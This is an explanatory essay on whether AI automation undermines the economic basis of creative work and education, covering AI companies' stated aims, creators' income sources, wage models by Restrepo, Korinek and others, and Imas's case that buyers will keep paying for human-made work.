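# Does AI automation of creative and educational work threaten the economic basis of human creativity and learning?

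## What exactly is said to be under threat?

The economic basis of creativity and learning is the income that supports people while they write, draw, compose, teach or do research, and during the years it takes to learn how. It comes from sales, wages and grants, or from the higher earnings that study brings later. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, can now do much of the same work at a small fraction of the cost. Some people conclude that the income will largely disappear. Others answer that machines took over most farm work long ago, yet the farmers' descendants found other jobs and many people still grow vegetables for pleasure.

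### The argument

In its plainest form the pessimistic case has four premises:

1. AI companies aim to build systems that can do most paid work, and to sell that work for less than people charge.
2. People mostly earn money by creating, and spend money on learning, because the result is useful to someone: a logo, a translation, a trained accountant.
3. Once a machine supplies the same result cheaply, that pay goes.
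4. What keeps its price is what people buy because a human did it, and that is mainly entertainment.

If all four hold, creative work and education will earn next to nothing outside entertainment.

The premises differ a good deal in strength. Few people would deny that most of the pay depends on usefulness. But the companies may not achieve their aim, and the conclusion depends on their success.

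The argument that cheap machines will eliminate people's pay also leaves out demand. A person can always sell at the machine's price, so pay falls towards that price rather than to zero, and what people then earn depends partly on how much more customers buy. *Four Futures for Cognitive Labor*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to writing and research. The internet already offers practically unlimited free text, so readers have all the ordinary text they want, but they would still read more of the very best. If AI helps more people write at that level and demand keeps up, writing could become a larger industry. If demand grows too slowly, ever fewer people will meet it using more capital, as happened when farming was mechanised. The optimistic scenario assumes that the best work still needs a person somewhere in the process, which AI companies hope to change.

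The premise about entertainment is the weakest. Patients may want a human nurse and parents a human teacher. The economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for everything that people value partly because a human provides it. OpenAI seems to agree. According to The Decoder, a policy paper from the company proposes that anyone who loses a job to AI should be able to find work in care, which it defines to include education, childcare, elder care and health. The paper also proposes a "family benefit" to give care work economic recognition, which suggests that the company does not expect buyers alone to pay for all of it.

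A more general worry about labour and capital underlies the one about art and schooling. An essay on capital after human-level AI, written for readers concerned with AI risk, argues that owners of capital, which includes data centres and software as well as money, will have less and less reason to pay people. At present it is hard to buy talent, because talented people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many care more about their art or science than about salary. But an AI system that matches the most talented people can be copied, so anyone with enough computing power can have the same ability without hiring them.

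The essay applies the same point to governments. Since the industrial revolution, states have needed skilled workers to compete, which has given them a selfish reason to educate their citizens. If machines do the skilled work, goodwill is the only reason left. The essay's main concern is that people would lose their leverage, and with it the chance to rise in society or change anything through their own work. It is less concerned with poverty, since a basic income could prevent that.

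### What the companies say they want

The bluntest statement of what is under threat is in OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In it, OpenAI undertook to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic models often use a stricter definition, under which AGI can do all the economically valuable work that people do, given enough computing power. The difference between "most" and "all" matters because displaced people would look for jobs in the remaining work.

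*Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, does not define the economic basis said to be under threat. Altman (2026) wrote that people will find new ways to generate value, and also that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part. The second remark suggests that he does not expect ordinary wages to continue as before.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its formal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This statement, from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, does not mention automating work. But its reported pitch to investors included a market estimate based on all the work that AI models could do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate shows how far AI’s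 funny numbers*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would put its total addressable market above $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale, so the figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Alex Brunicki, a venture investor, told Nolan that the market for such products is in effect the labour market for the same output. Fred Hickey, a technology analyst, called the number absurd.

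Anthropic's spending fits its pitch better than its formal purpose does. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) put the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and its future obligations for cloud, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. Revenue seems unlikely to cover those obligations unless customers give AI a good part of the work they now pay people to do, or find a great deal of new work for it.

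Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, attributes the aim of automating work to its competitors and denies sharing it. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence "towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. Entrepreneur gave the start-up Mechanize as an example of such a company. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* quotes a longer letter from August 2026, in which he claimed that "invention, not automation" will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*, reported that he also predicted an "abundance of jobs" that month, including careers such as world builder and personal biologist. Meta competes with the companies it describes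 and sells AI itself, so its statements are weak evidence of their motives or of AI's effect on employment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both sides. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* (Ojha) summarises his January 2026 essay as arguing that AI is a general substitute for labour, because the new jobs that would normally appear are also the kind of thinking work that AI does well. Fortune (2026) reported that by May he was citing the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that greater efficiency can raise total demand, which would mean more work overall. He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest component limits the speed of the whole system. If AI does nine tenths of a job, the human tenth limits how fast the job gets done.

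So a modest version of the premise about aims is true. Leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most paid work, and at least one reportedly estimates the size of its market on that basis. Their leaders disagree about whether people would stop earning if they succeed.

### What AI can already do

As of late 2026, a general-purpose model can write a competent article, legal draft or short story within minutes. Other systems turn a written description into a finished illustration, a video clip or a complete song with vocals. In scholarship, models search and summarise the literature, write code for analyses and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) noted that companies in games, film, interior design and advertising had already begun to use AI in place of human artists. An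 IMF article (December 2025) argued that AI cannot replace the creators of the future, because a model that knew only the music made before the Beatles could not have predicted "Yesterday", and today's models are in the same position towards songs that nobody has written yet. The new proofs are evidence against the general form of that claim, since they too were absent from the training data, although a proof can be tested for correctness and a song cannot. The claim also matters less for income, because most paid creative work, such as packaging, background music and product descriptions, requires far less originality than "Yesterday", and AI need only match that work for human creators to lose the income from it.

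### How creators earn a living

Selling works is only one of at least six kinds of income that creative people draw on, and AI affects these in different ways.

Commissions are the most directly at risk. A client who orders a logo, a jingle or a translation wants work that fits a brief, and often does not care who made it. Salaries come next. Newspapers, game studios and advertising agencies employ people to produce this kind of work, and if AI lets them produce twice as much, their employer can either maintain the same output with fewer staff or keep everyone and sell more.

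Writers and musicians who sell copies, whether as books, recordings or streams, are in a different position because their buyers often want a particular author or band. The danger for them is market dilution, in which AI output floods the same shops and playlists and takes attention and money from their work without copying any one piece. AI could either reduce or add to income from licensing, such as fees for using a photograph in a brochure or a song in a film. A generated picture can replace a stock photograph, but AI companies might also buy licences because they need human work to train on. Hazra and colleagues want collective licensing and royalties to make these companies pay.

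Subsidies from arts councils, foundations, universities or a well-off spouse do not depend on the market price of the work. AI can affect them only by changing how much funders are willing or able to give.

That leaves income from second jobs, which debates about AI and art tend to overlook. Many novelists, composers and painters live on other work, often copywriting, translation or teaching. If AI takes over that work, a novelist can lose the income that pays for writing novels, even if no reader ever buys a machine-written one.

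### Why anyone pays for education

Economists give three reasons for paying to learn. Education makes people more productive, and employers pay more for productive workers. It also signals ability, because a hard degree shows that its holder is clever and persistent, even if the job never uses what they studied. And some people simply enjoy learning. The college wage premium, which is how much more graduates earn than people who stopped at high school, combines the effects of productivity and signaling, and we can't tell from the premium alone how much each contributes.

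AI most clearly affects the productivity motive. In *AI is here. So, what do we teach?*, an educator who writes as avnarla argues that society has long sold education as preparation for a job, and that this story fails once a computer can do anything students learn to do at a fraction of the cost. The usual response is to fall back on critical thinking or creativity as something only humans have, but avnarla has little faith in this response. The argument is weaker in the period before AI can do everything, because knowledge that lets someone direct an AI system or notice its mistakes may gain value while the routine part of the same course loses it.

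Grades can stop working as a signal of ability to employers in two ways. If students hand in machine-written essays, grades no longer separate the able from the rest, and employers stop trusting them. Supervised exams could fix that problem. But they would not help if employers no longer needed much human ability, because employers would then have no reason to pay for evidence of it, however reliable.

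Enjoyment is the one motive for learning that AI does not weaken, and a cheap, patient AI tutor may even strengthen it. But enjoyment motivates rather little of the current spending on education. Students borrow against future salaries, parents save to improve their children's prospects, and governments justify education budgets by growth and tax revenue. Universities would probably be much smaller if people funded them only out of a love of learning.

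### The farming reply

Meta uses the comparison with farming to support its own case. Zuckerberg says that 200 years ago, 90 percent of people were farmers growing food to survive. In his account, technology freed them from this work, and they advanced science and health and spent more time on creativity, culture and each other.

This reply combines two claims. The first is that people displaced by machines find other paid work. The second is that people who can no longer sell paintings will still paint, just as people who no longer need to grow food still garden. Either claim could be true without the other, and neither implies that people will keep earning money from creative work. An illustrator who retrains as a care assistant has found other work but lost the pay for illustrating. People who garden for pleasure likewise earn nothing from it.

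Each claim has its own weak point. *What Will We Do?*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the claim about jobs. It argues that displaced workers could find other work in the past because machines took over physical and routine tasks and left judgement, creativity and social intelligence to people. Zuckerberg's version is open to this objection because creativity is among the things his freed farmers turned to. If machines are good at that too, the comparison holds only if people have some other kind of work to move into. They may have, since in some economic models people go on earning wages even after machines can do every task that growth depends on.

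The same essay disputes the claim about the activity, arguing that free time does not make artists. Bach wrote cantatas because he had a weekly deadline and a choir that needed music. The essay reports that more than half of American adults do something artistic but only 2 percent centre their lives on it, and it attributes the difference to an inner drive that money and leisure cannot supply. But if drive makes the artist, the driven few will keep making art without a market, though they will have less time for it.

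### Income, activity and skill

Much of the disagreement comes from people defending different things: income, activity or skill. Income is the money that creating or learning brings in. Activity is whether people keep writing, composing and studying at all. Skill is whether they can do these things well, and whether enough of them can to teach the next generation.

People often have one of these without the others. An amateur choir sings without earning an income. A translator who now corrects machine drafts may keep the same salary but gradually lose the ability to translate from scratch. A student who lets a chatbot do the exercises loses skill years before any income is at stake. Hazra and colleagues list damage to learning as a separate risk from the erosion of creative labour markets. They cite an experiment in which students who relied on GPT-4 during maths practice did worse once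 they had to work alone.

Skill can also matter to people who do not have it. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, by neosimbionte, summarises a February 2026 working paper in which the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model this. In their model, good decisions need general knowledge that a whole community shares, and capable AI can improve people's decisions in the short term while that shared knowledge slowly erodes. Nobody goes hungry if hobby gardeners are bad at gardening, but a society may still want people who can tell a sound diagnosis or a sound history from a plausible one.

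The three are linked mostly because income gives people time for the years of practice that turn an activity into a skill. A loss of pay could therefore eventually reduce the other two, even if people stayed as keen as before.

### How economists measure the effect

Income is the easiest of the three to measure, and most of the evidence about it rests on a few tools. One is the exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually split the job into tasks and judge each one. A high score does not mean that the jobs will disappear, because a translator who loses their job to AI has the same score as one who uses it to do twice as much work and earns more.

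To measure AI's effect on work, economists compare changes in an affected group with changes in a similar, less affected one, a method called difference-in-differences. If job posts for writers fell by 25 percent and posts for manual work fell by 5 percent over the same months, they would attribute the extra 20 points to AI. Hazra and colleagues cite research that found a 21 percent fall in weekly posts for automation-prone work, such as writing and web development, relative to manual-intensive work after the release of ChatGPT. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a general slump. But it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together, so if demand for online writing was already falling for some other reason, economists would wrongly attribute that decline to AI. The number of job posts also doesn't show what happened to the pay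 of those who still found work.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. It can fall while wages rise. If an economy earns 100 and pays workers 60, then later earns 200 and pays them 80, pay has risen by a third but the labour share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. The labour share covers the whole economy, so it bears on whether people in general can live by working, but it could stay steady even if all of a country's illustrators became nurses.

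## If machines can do the work, what will people be paid for it?

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models individual wages, assuming that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, people still earn wages, but no skill can earn more than the cost of replacing it with a machine. An illustrator, for example, could earn no more for a day's drawing than it would cost to have a machine draw equally well. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

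### The ceiling on pay

Restrepo treats people and computers as two ways of getting the same thing done. For each kind of work:

work done = labour + compute ÷ α

Labour is human time, and compute is the computing power that the economy assigns to this work. α (alpha) is the amount of compute that matches one person. If it takes 50 units of compute to match one illustrator, three illustrators and 100 units produce as much as five illustrators. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, where compute also stands for the energy that machines use. Replacing people may still not be worthwhile, because α may be very large.

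The limit on pay follows from this. A client who can get the same work from a machine has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. In Restrepo's formula:

wage ≤ A × α

Here A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces, which is also the price of that unit in a competitive market. If someone can do several tasks, α is measured on the task where replacing them takes the most compute, since they can earn the most there. People earn exactly A × α when machines also do the same task, and less when only people still do it.

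Suppose a person takes one day to draw a picture, and buyers like a machine's version just as much. An illustrator can then earn no more per day from drawing than the price of the machine's picture, whether that is $2 or $200. A wage of $2 a day is still positive, but nobody could live on it, and an illustrator who could earn $90 a day in a shop would work there instead. So even if wages stay above zero, whether illustrators can make a living from drawing depends on how much the machine's pictures cost.

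In the model, each extra unit of compute can always produce something else of value, so A settles at a positive level even as data centres multiply. If compute instead became almost free, every wage would fall with it.

### Why some art might stay human

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A growing economy needs more and more bottleneck work, such as growing food, producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. If the amount of this work stays fixed, either growth stops or the work becomes enormously valuable. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and without the price of that work rising very far. His examples of this are arts and crafts, literature, design, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and he suspects that academic economics belongs there too. The examples place scientific research in the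 first group and art in the second, but they are only illustrations, because the boundary depends on what people want in future.

Machines eventually do all types of bottleneck work. Suppose, for example, that only people did science. Compute would keep growing while the number of scientists did not, so the economy would have more and more of everything else but the same amount of science. Additional science would eventually become valuable enough to justify moving compute into it. Scientists could keep working alongside the machines, but they would earn only the value of the compute their work saved.

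This seems to contradict the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything. On that theory, people and AI might each specialise in different bottleneck work. Restrepo replies that the theory does not require both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, as AI is in this comparison, it makes both goods because the small country cannot supply enough of either.

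Art and literature may escape automation because growth does not push their price up in the same way, but this also keeps artists' pay down. Suppose a machine's picture costs $200, but there are so many illustrators that clients pay only $120 for a day's work. Clients would keep hiring illustrators, but would switch to machines if the illustrators' price rose above $200. Supplementary work can therefore provide a steady job, but not pay that keeps rising with the rest of the economy.

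Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. In his paper, he suggests only that much of today's work "may never be automated". Being unimportant protects a job only if the machine is expensive. A machine that makes a picture for $2 undercuts an illustrator who charges $120, no matter how little economic growth depends on pictures.

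Creative pay could also fall because more people want to do creative work. *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's (2025) formal response to Restrepo's paper, suggests that people who have met their basic needs may look for work that lets them express themselves or keep learning, and that full automation might frustrate this desire. If this desire leads many more people to offer pictures to the same number of buyers, the price of a picture will fall.

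### Why the labour share disappears but total wages hold up

Output in Restrepo's model grows as fast as compute does, while the ceiling on each skill stays where it is. Wages therefore make up a smaller and smaller part of national income. The labour share can be no higher than:

human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Human compute is the computing power it would take to replace everyone. Restrepo puts it at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for each person. He puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate, and the long-run limit at perhaps 10⁵⁴. With eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of between eight thousand and eight million to equal human compute, so the labour share could take a long time to disappear. These figures are very rough. They rest on estimates of how much processing a brain does, and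 a machine may need far less for a task such as writing a press release.

Even so, total wages never fall below what people earned before there was any compute. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they always did. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving them there would raise total output. But in a competitive economy no such move can raise output, so their wages outside must be at least as high as before.

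That guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the comparison is with an economy that has no computers. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of people's jobs. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a whole, so illustrators could lose most of their income while other workers gain.

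### How well do the assumptions hold?

The ceiling on pay requires only that buyers would accept the machine's version and that sellers charge roughly what it costs to produce. If a few companies controlled all the compute and charged far more than that, the ceiling for illustrators would rise. But Restrepo assumes that workers receive the value of what they produce. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could also gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive that value.

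His conclusion about total wages also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If land, energy and metals were scarce too, workers in the zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand their supply. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. But some people own none, and a painter who rents a studio would have to pay higher rent.

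Compute may also grow more slowly than he assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Such delays would help many workers, but they would help illustrators and copywriters less, because AI can already do much of their work for a small fraction of what they charge.

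The assumption that matters most for art is that α is finite even when people value the "human touch". Restrepo asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He thinks that enough compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute could hardly replace athletes, because sport depends on human struggle and achievement. If some readers feel the same way about novelists, machines can't cap what those readers will pay, so artists' pay depends heavily on how many buyers want a human maker.

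Thompson and colleagues also object that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things like health care, entertainment and education. This demand could raise the pay of artists and teachers, but no higher than the cost of replacing them with a machine, except where buyers refuse the machine.

### When does it pay to learn something?

Restrepo takes people's skills as given and does not model how they acquire them. But his wage formula implies a rule for education, at least for people who learn in order to earn more. This rule is an inference from the model and not one of his results. Training pays only if the extra compute it saves is worth more than the training costs:

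A × (α after training − α before training), added up over the years of use > cost of training

The cost includes the wages students give up while they study. Later years should count for less in the formula, because money now is worth more than money later.

Suppose a machine could replace an untrained worker for $100 a day and a trained one for $150. At 220 working days a year, training adds at most $11,000 a year. Over 20 years, at a 5 percent discount rate, that is worth about $137,000 today, so a $100,000 course pays off. If the machine that replaces the trained worker costs only $130 a day, the benefit falls to about $82,000 and the same course loses money. It also loses money if the gap starts at $50 a day but better software closes it after five years, because the benefit is only about $48,000.

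In all three cases the trained worker still earns at least $100 a day. So education can stop paying off even while wages remain decent, because the return depends on the gap between trained and untrained pay. Students also have to guess how long that gap will last, which is hard when algorithms improve quickly.

Tasks that are difficult for people may be easy for a computer. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that adding up numbers takes a machine very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal. A student could therefore work hard for years to learn a skill that takes little computation to automate. In one version of their model, a worker's training loses all its extra value once machines reach that worker's level of skill, and the workers who have invested most in their skills lose the most.

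### Gradual and sudden change

Restrepo considers two extreme ways of reaching the economy he describes. In one, the algorithms arrive first and compute is scarce, so companies wait to automate each task until they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. They begin with the tasks that need the least compute, and workers gradually move to tasks that aren't yet automated. Pay for a particular skill may fall for a while during each move, but total wages rise throughout.

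In the other case, compute is plentiful and the algorithms are missing. Companies automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Employment in that task drops at once, but wages for people with the skill it requires may rise or fall, depending partly on how much more productive the economy becomes. When companies automate the last task that uses the skill, those wages must fall, because workers immediately lose the extra pay they earned for doing something the economy badly needed and nobody else could do.

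Illustration looks closer to the sudden case. Generating a picture costs little compared with what a person charges, so clients had little reason to wait once the software was good enough. Sudden change is more dangerous for students because pay may look best just before it falls. Restrepo expects people to earn large temporary premiums for work that machines can't yet do, and these could attract students into training for work that no longer pays well by the time they finish.

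### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model wages on the way to AGI, assuming that machines take over human tasks in order of how much computation each one requires. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages for the remaining human work, but displaced workers also crowd into that work, which lowers them. Investment in new machines and data centres helps workers, because the machines' extra output increases demand for the human work that goes with it. Wages in the model therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

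If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, wages can keep rising indefinitely. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run if the part of work that only people can do shrinks by 9 percent a year, and they collapse if it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. But there may well be a limit, since a human brain has finite capacity. In that case machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

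They simulate four possible futures:

- **Business as usual.** Automation removes 1 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise roughly in line with it.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** AI quickly takes over much of today's work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

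The last of these is encouraging for workers as a group, but a novelist who paid the rent by copywriting would find it hard to go nine years without that income.

This collapse in wages is compatible with Restrepo's finding that total wages do not fall. Restrepo compares wages after full automation with wages before any automation, while Korinek and Suh compare them with the peak in between. For a given level of technology in Korinek and Suh's model, wages are the same under full automation as with no automation. They are higher in between because machines do part of the work and human labour is scarce. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, total pay falls by about 85 percent from its peak. People who work today already benefit from a good deal of automation, so the comparison with the peak is a better guide to what they could lose.

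Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model and give it a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI speeds up research enough, new technology can make wages grow again after a collapse.

Governments could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing if there were enough "nostalgic jobs", their term for roles like priest or judge that society may prefer to keep human. But in their simulation of a government that slows automation to help wages, the loss of output is small at first and eventually grows to almost everything that full automation could have produced.

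### Does it matter what AI is good at?

Present AI systems are better at some tasks than others, though the discussion so far has treated AI as a single force that gets steadily stronger. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) shows that this unevenness affects what people earn. In its model, each problem requires two kinds of knowledge. AI is better than people at one and worse at the other, and people and AI can ask each other for help when they get stuck.

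Suppose, for example, that AI draws comics better than a particular author but tells worse stories. If AI gets even better at drawing, the author earns more, because more comics now need only a good story. If AI gets better at storytelling instead, the effect depends on whether the author and AI can combine their work. If they can, the author earns less, because AI can now handle stories that would have required the author's help.

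The result can reverse if the author and AI cannot combine partial solutions, so that whoever helps must be able to produce the whole comic. Some comics are too hard for the author to draw, and requests for help with those waste the author's time. When AI gets better at storytelling, it can finish some of these comics alone. If AI is far enough ahead of the author at drawing, this eliminates more useless requests than useful ones, and the author's income rises.

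Much creative work is easy to divide. For example, a person can write the words of a song and a machine can compose the tune. This makes the first case, in which well-rounded AI is bad for pay, seem more likely. In that case, if people are good enough at what they do best, labour income is highest when AI excels where they are weak and is as poor as possible where they are strong. AI companies are instead aiming for high performance at every task. However, Ide and Talamàs's argument is theoretical. They note that existing studies of people working with AI typically do not separate the two cases, and their model leaves out changes in the price of the product and differences between workers.

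### Three scenarios to 2030

All these models describe long-run forces, and none includes an estimate of what a designer might earn in four years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from The Anthropic Institute, gives figures for the nearer future in the United States. It divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group includes managers, professionals, office staff, and people in education, arts, design and media. The other group does work such as construction, cleaning and personal care, which AI does not directly affect in the model.

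In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of all work tasks in the economy by 2030. It does 12 percent in the substantial scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. That 30 percent is about half of what cognitive workers did in 2025. The scenarios also differ in how much of this work AI does without a person and in how many new tasks appear for people.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
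|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
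| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The average wage rises in every scenario, even when cognitive workers do very badly. In the extreme scenario, their total pay is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI, because there are fewer jobs and each pays less. Other workers gain almost exactly as much as cognitive workers lose, and the owners of capital receive nearly all the growth. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would offset cognitive workers' loss, but they say that no society has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

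They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and think current data cannot rule out any of them. They did survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario.

One assumption that makes a large difference to the results is how readily investors supply more capital. If they respond weakly, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. Korinek and Suh describe the same race between automation and capital accumulation, but over a longer period.

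The second is how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts at once, cognitive wages are 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, cognitive wages are 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Freelance illustrators and translators negotiate a price for each commission, so their losses would probably come mostly from lower pay. Staff at a newspaper or a university would be more likely to lose their jobs.

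The model probably understates the harm to people who change occupation. In the model, a designer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The model also gives everyone in the cognitive group the same wage, so an illustrator whose work a machine can do for $2 earns as much as a surgeon.

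## Will people pay extra for what a human made?

If enough buyers insist on human work, people could keep earning money from creative work and teaching however cheap AI becomes. In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that enough buyers will. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes this view as an emerging consensus.

### The case for the relational sector

Imas points out that cheaper goods make people richer, because the same pay buys more. As people get richer, a larger share of their spending goes to things with an income elasticity above 1, meaning that spending on them grows faster than income. Imas thinks many of these things belong to his relational sector, where work is valued for the human behind it. Money and jobs would then move into that sector, as they once moved from farms to factories and offices.

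He uses the philosopher René Girard's idea of mimetic desire to explain why demand for people should grow so fast. People want things partly because others want them, and want them more if others can't have them. A wish to have what others lack is much harder to satisfy than a need for bread.

The relational sector extends well beyond entertainment to teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hospitality staff. Imas puts US employment in education, care, hospitality and similar services at nearly 50 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, quoted him as calling performers and art "red herrings". His favourite example is Starbucks, which automated its cafés and then began hiring more baristas. But the chief executive credited handwritten notes, ceramic cups and better seats, and better seats don't require more staff.

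Teaching and nursing could also stay human because AI may never do them well, according to *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026). AI learns from records, and in Wong's view no record contains what a teacher senses when a pupil has stopped following. He scored 746 US occupations on how much they involve caring for, persuading and instructing people. Common measures of exposure to AI largely miss this, and put nurses and primary school teachers close to office clerks and paralegals, whose work is much less personal. Wong considers the gap in the data permanent, but companies could record millions of lessons along with how well the pupils did afterwards, and train AI on those. Imas's argument does not depend on this gap, because it assumes that AI can do the work and that some buyers still want a person.

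### What income elasticity does to spending

Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on human-made goods. If prices stay the same, the new share is:

new share = old share × (new income ÷ old income)^(elasticity − 1)

| Income elasticity | Share after income doubles | Share after income rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14.1% | 31.6% |

The elasticity can't stay at 1.5 forever, because the share would eventually pass 100 percent. But the table shows why economists care whether it is above or below 1.

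The incomes of people who make these goods depend more on total spending and the number of makers than on the share of income people spend on the goods. If everyone's income doubles, spending on human-made goods rises by 87 percent with an income elasticity of 0.9, and to 2.8 times its previous level with an elasticity of 1.5. But even in the second case, if people who have lost other jobs triple the number of makers, then although society is twice as rich, each maker earns about 6 percent less than before.

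### Does history support it?

Imas's main historical evidence is a study of how spending and workers move between sectors as economies grow. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates how spending on agriculture, manufacturing and services depends on income and prices. It uses household surveys from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries since the Second World War. Services had the highest income elasticity and agriculture the lowest, and the differences did not fade as people got richer.

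They then used their model to separate the effect of rising incomes from that of changing prices. In the model's predictions, rising incomes accounted for over 73 percent of the movement of workers between sectors within countries. Imas, who cites the version published in 2021, gives the figure as over 75 percent. The result depends on the model, since the economist Timo Boppart found in an earlier study that incomes and prices contributed about equally.

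The finding supports the first half of Imas's argument, that richer people want different things, but it is little evidence of whether they prefer those things to come from humans. Services include insurance, streaming and software as well as nursing, and until recently customers who wanted a lesson or a diagnosis had to get it from a human.

Imas offers more direct evidence from US household spending in 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. That suggests an elasticity above 1 for these categories. But a restaurant bill covers food and rent as well as service, and parents who pay for a private school may mainly want good exam results rather than human teaching.

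Imas limits his claim in several ways. He calls it "a big if" whether AI will be able to replicate human production. He accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also thinks the argument works best for rich countries, because poorer ones have built their economies on making standard goods for export. He told Lichtenberg that the hopeful outcome depends on how quickly AI arrives, since workers need time to move.

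### How much is exclusivity worth?

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people value a thing more when others can't have it. In one experiment, participants earned $15 for a simple task and could then spend it on a specially designed T-shirt. In some groups, the experimenters announced that they would bar a few people at random from buying. The people who could still buy were willing to pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy, and the average was nearly 50 percent higher.

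Another experiment used a print of a painting by one of the two economists. The median participant would pay $4 if all 100 participants had the chance to buy it, and $6 if a random draw excluded 40 of them.

Neither experiment compared human work with machine work, and a company can make factory goods exclusive by producing fewer of them. Imas therefore ran another study, with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been used to make them. Offering a single copy instead of many raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and AI-generated prints by 21 percent. Imas attributes the difference to people assuming that an AI picture can always be reproduced, whatever the seller says.

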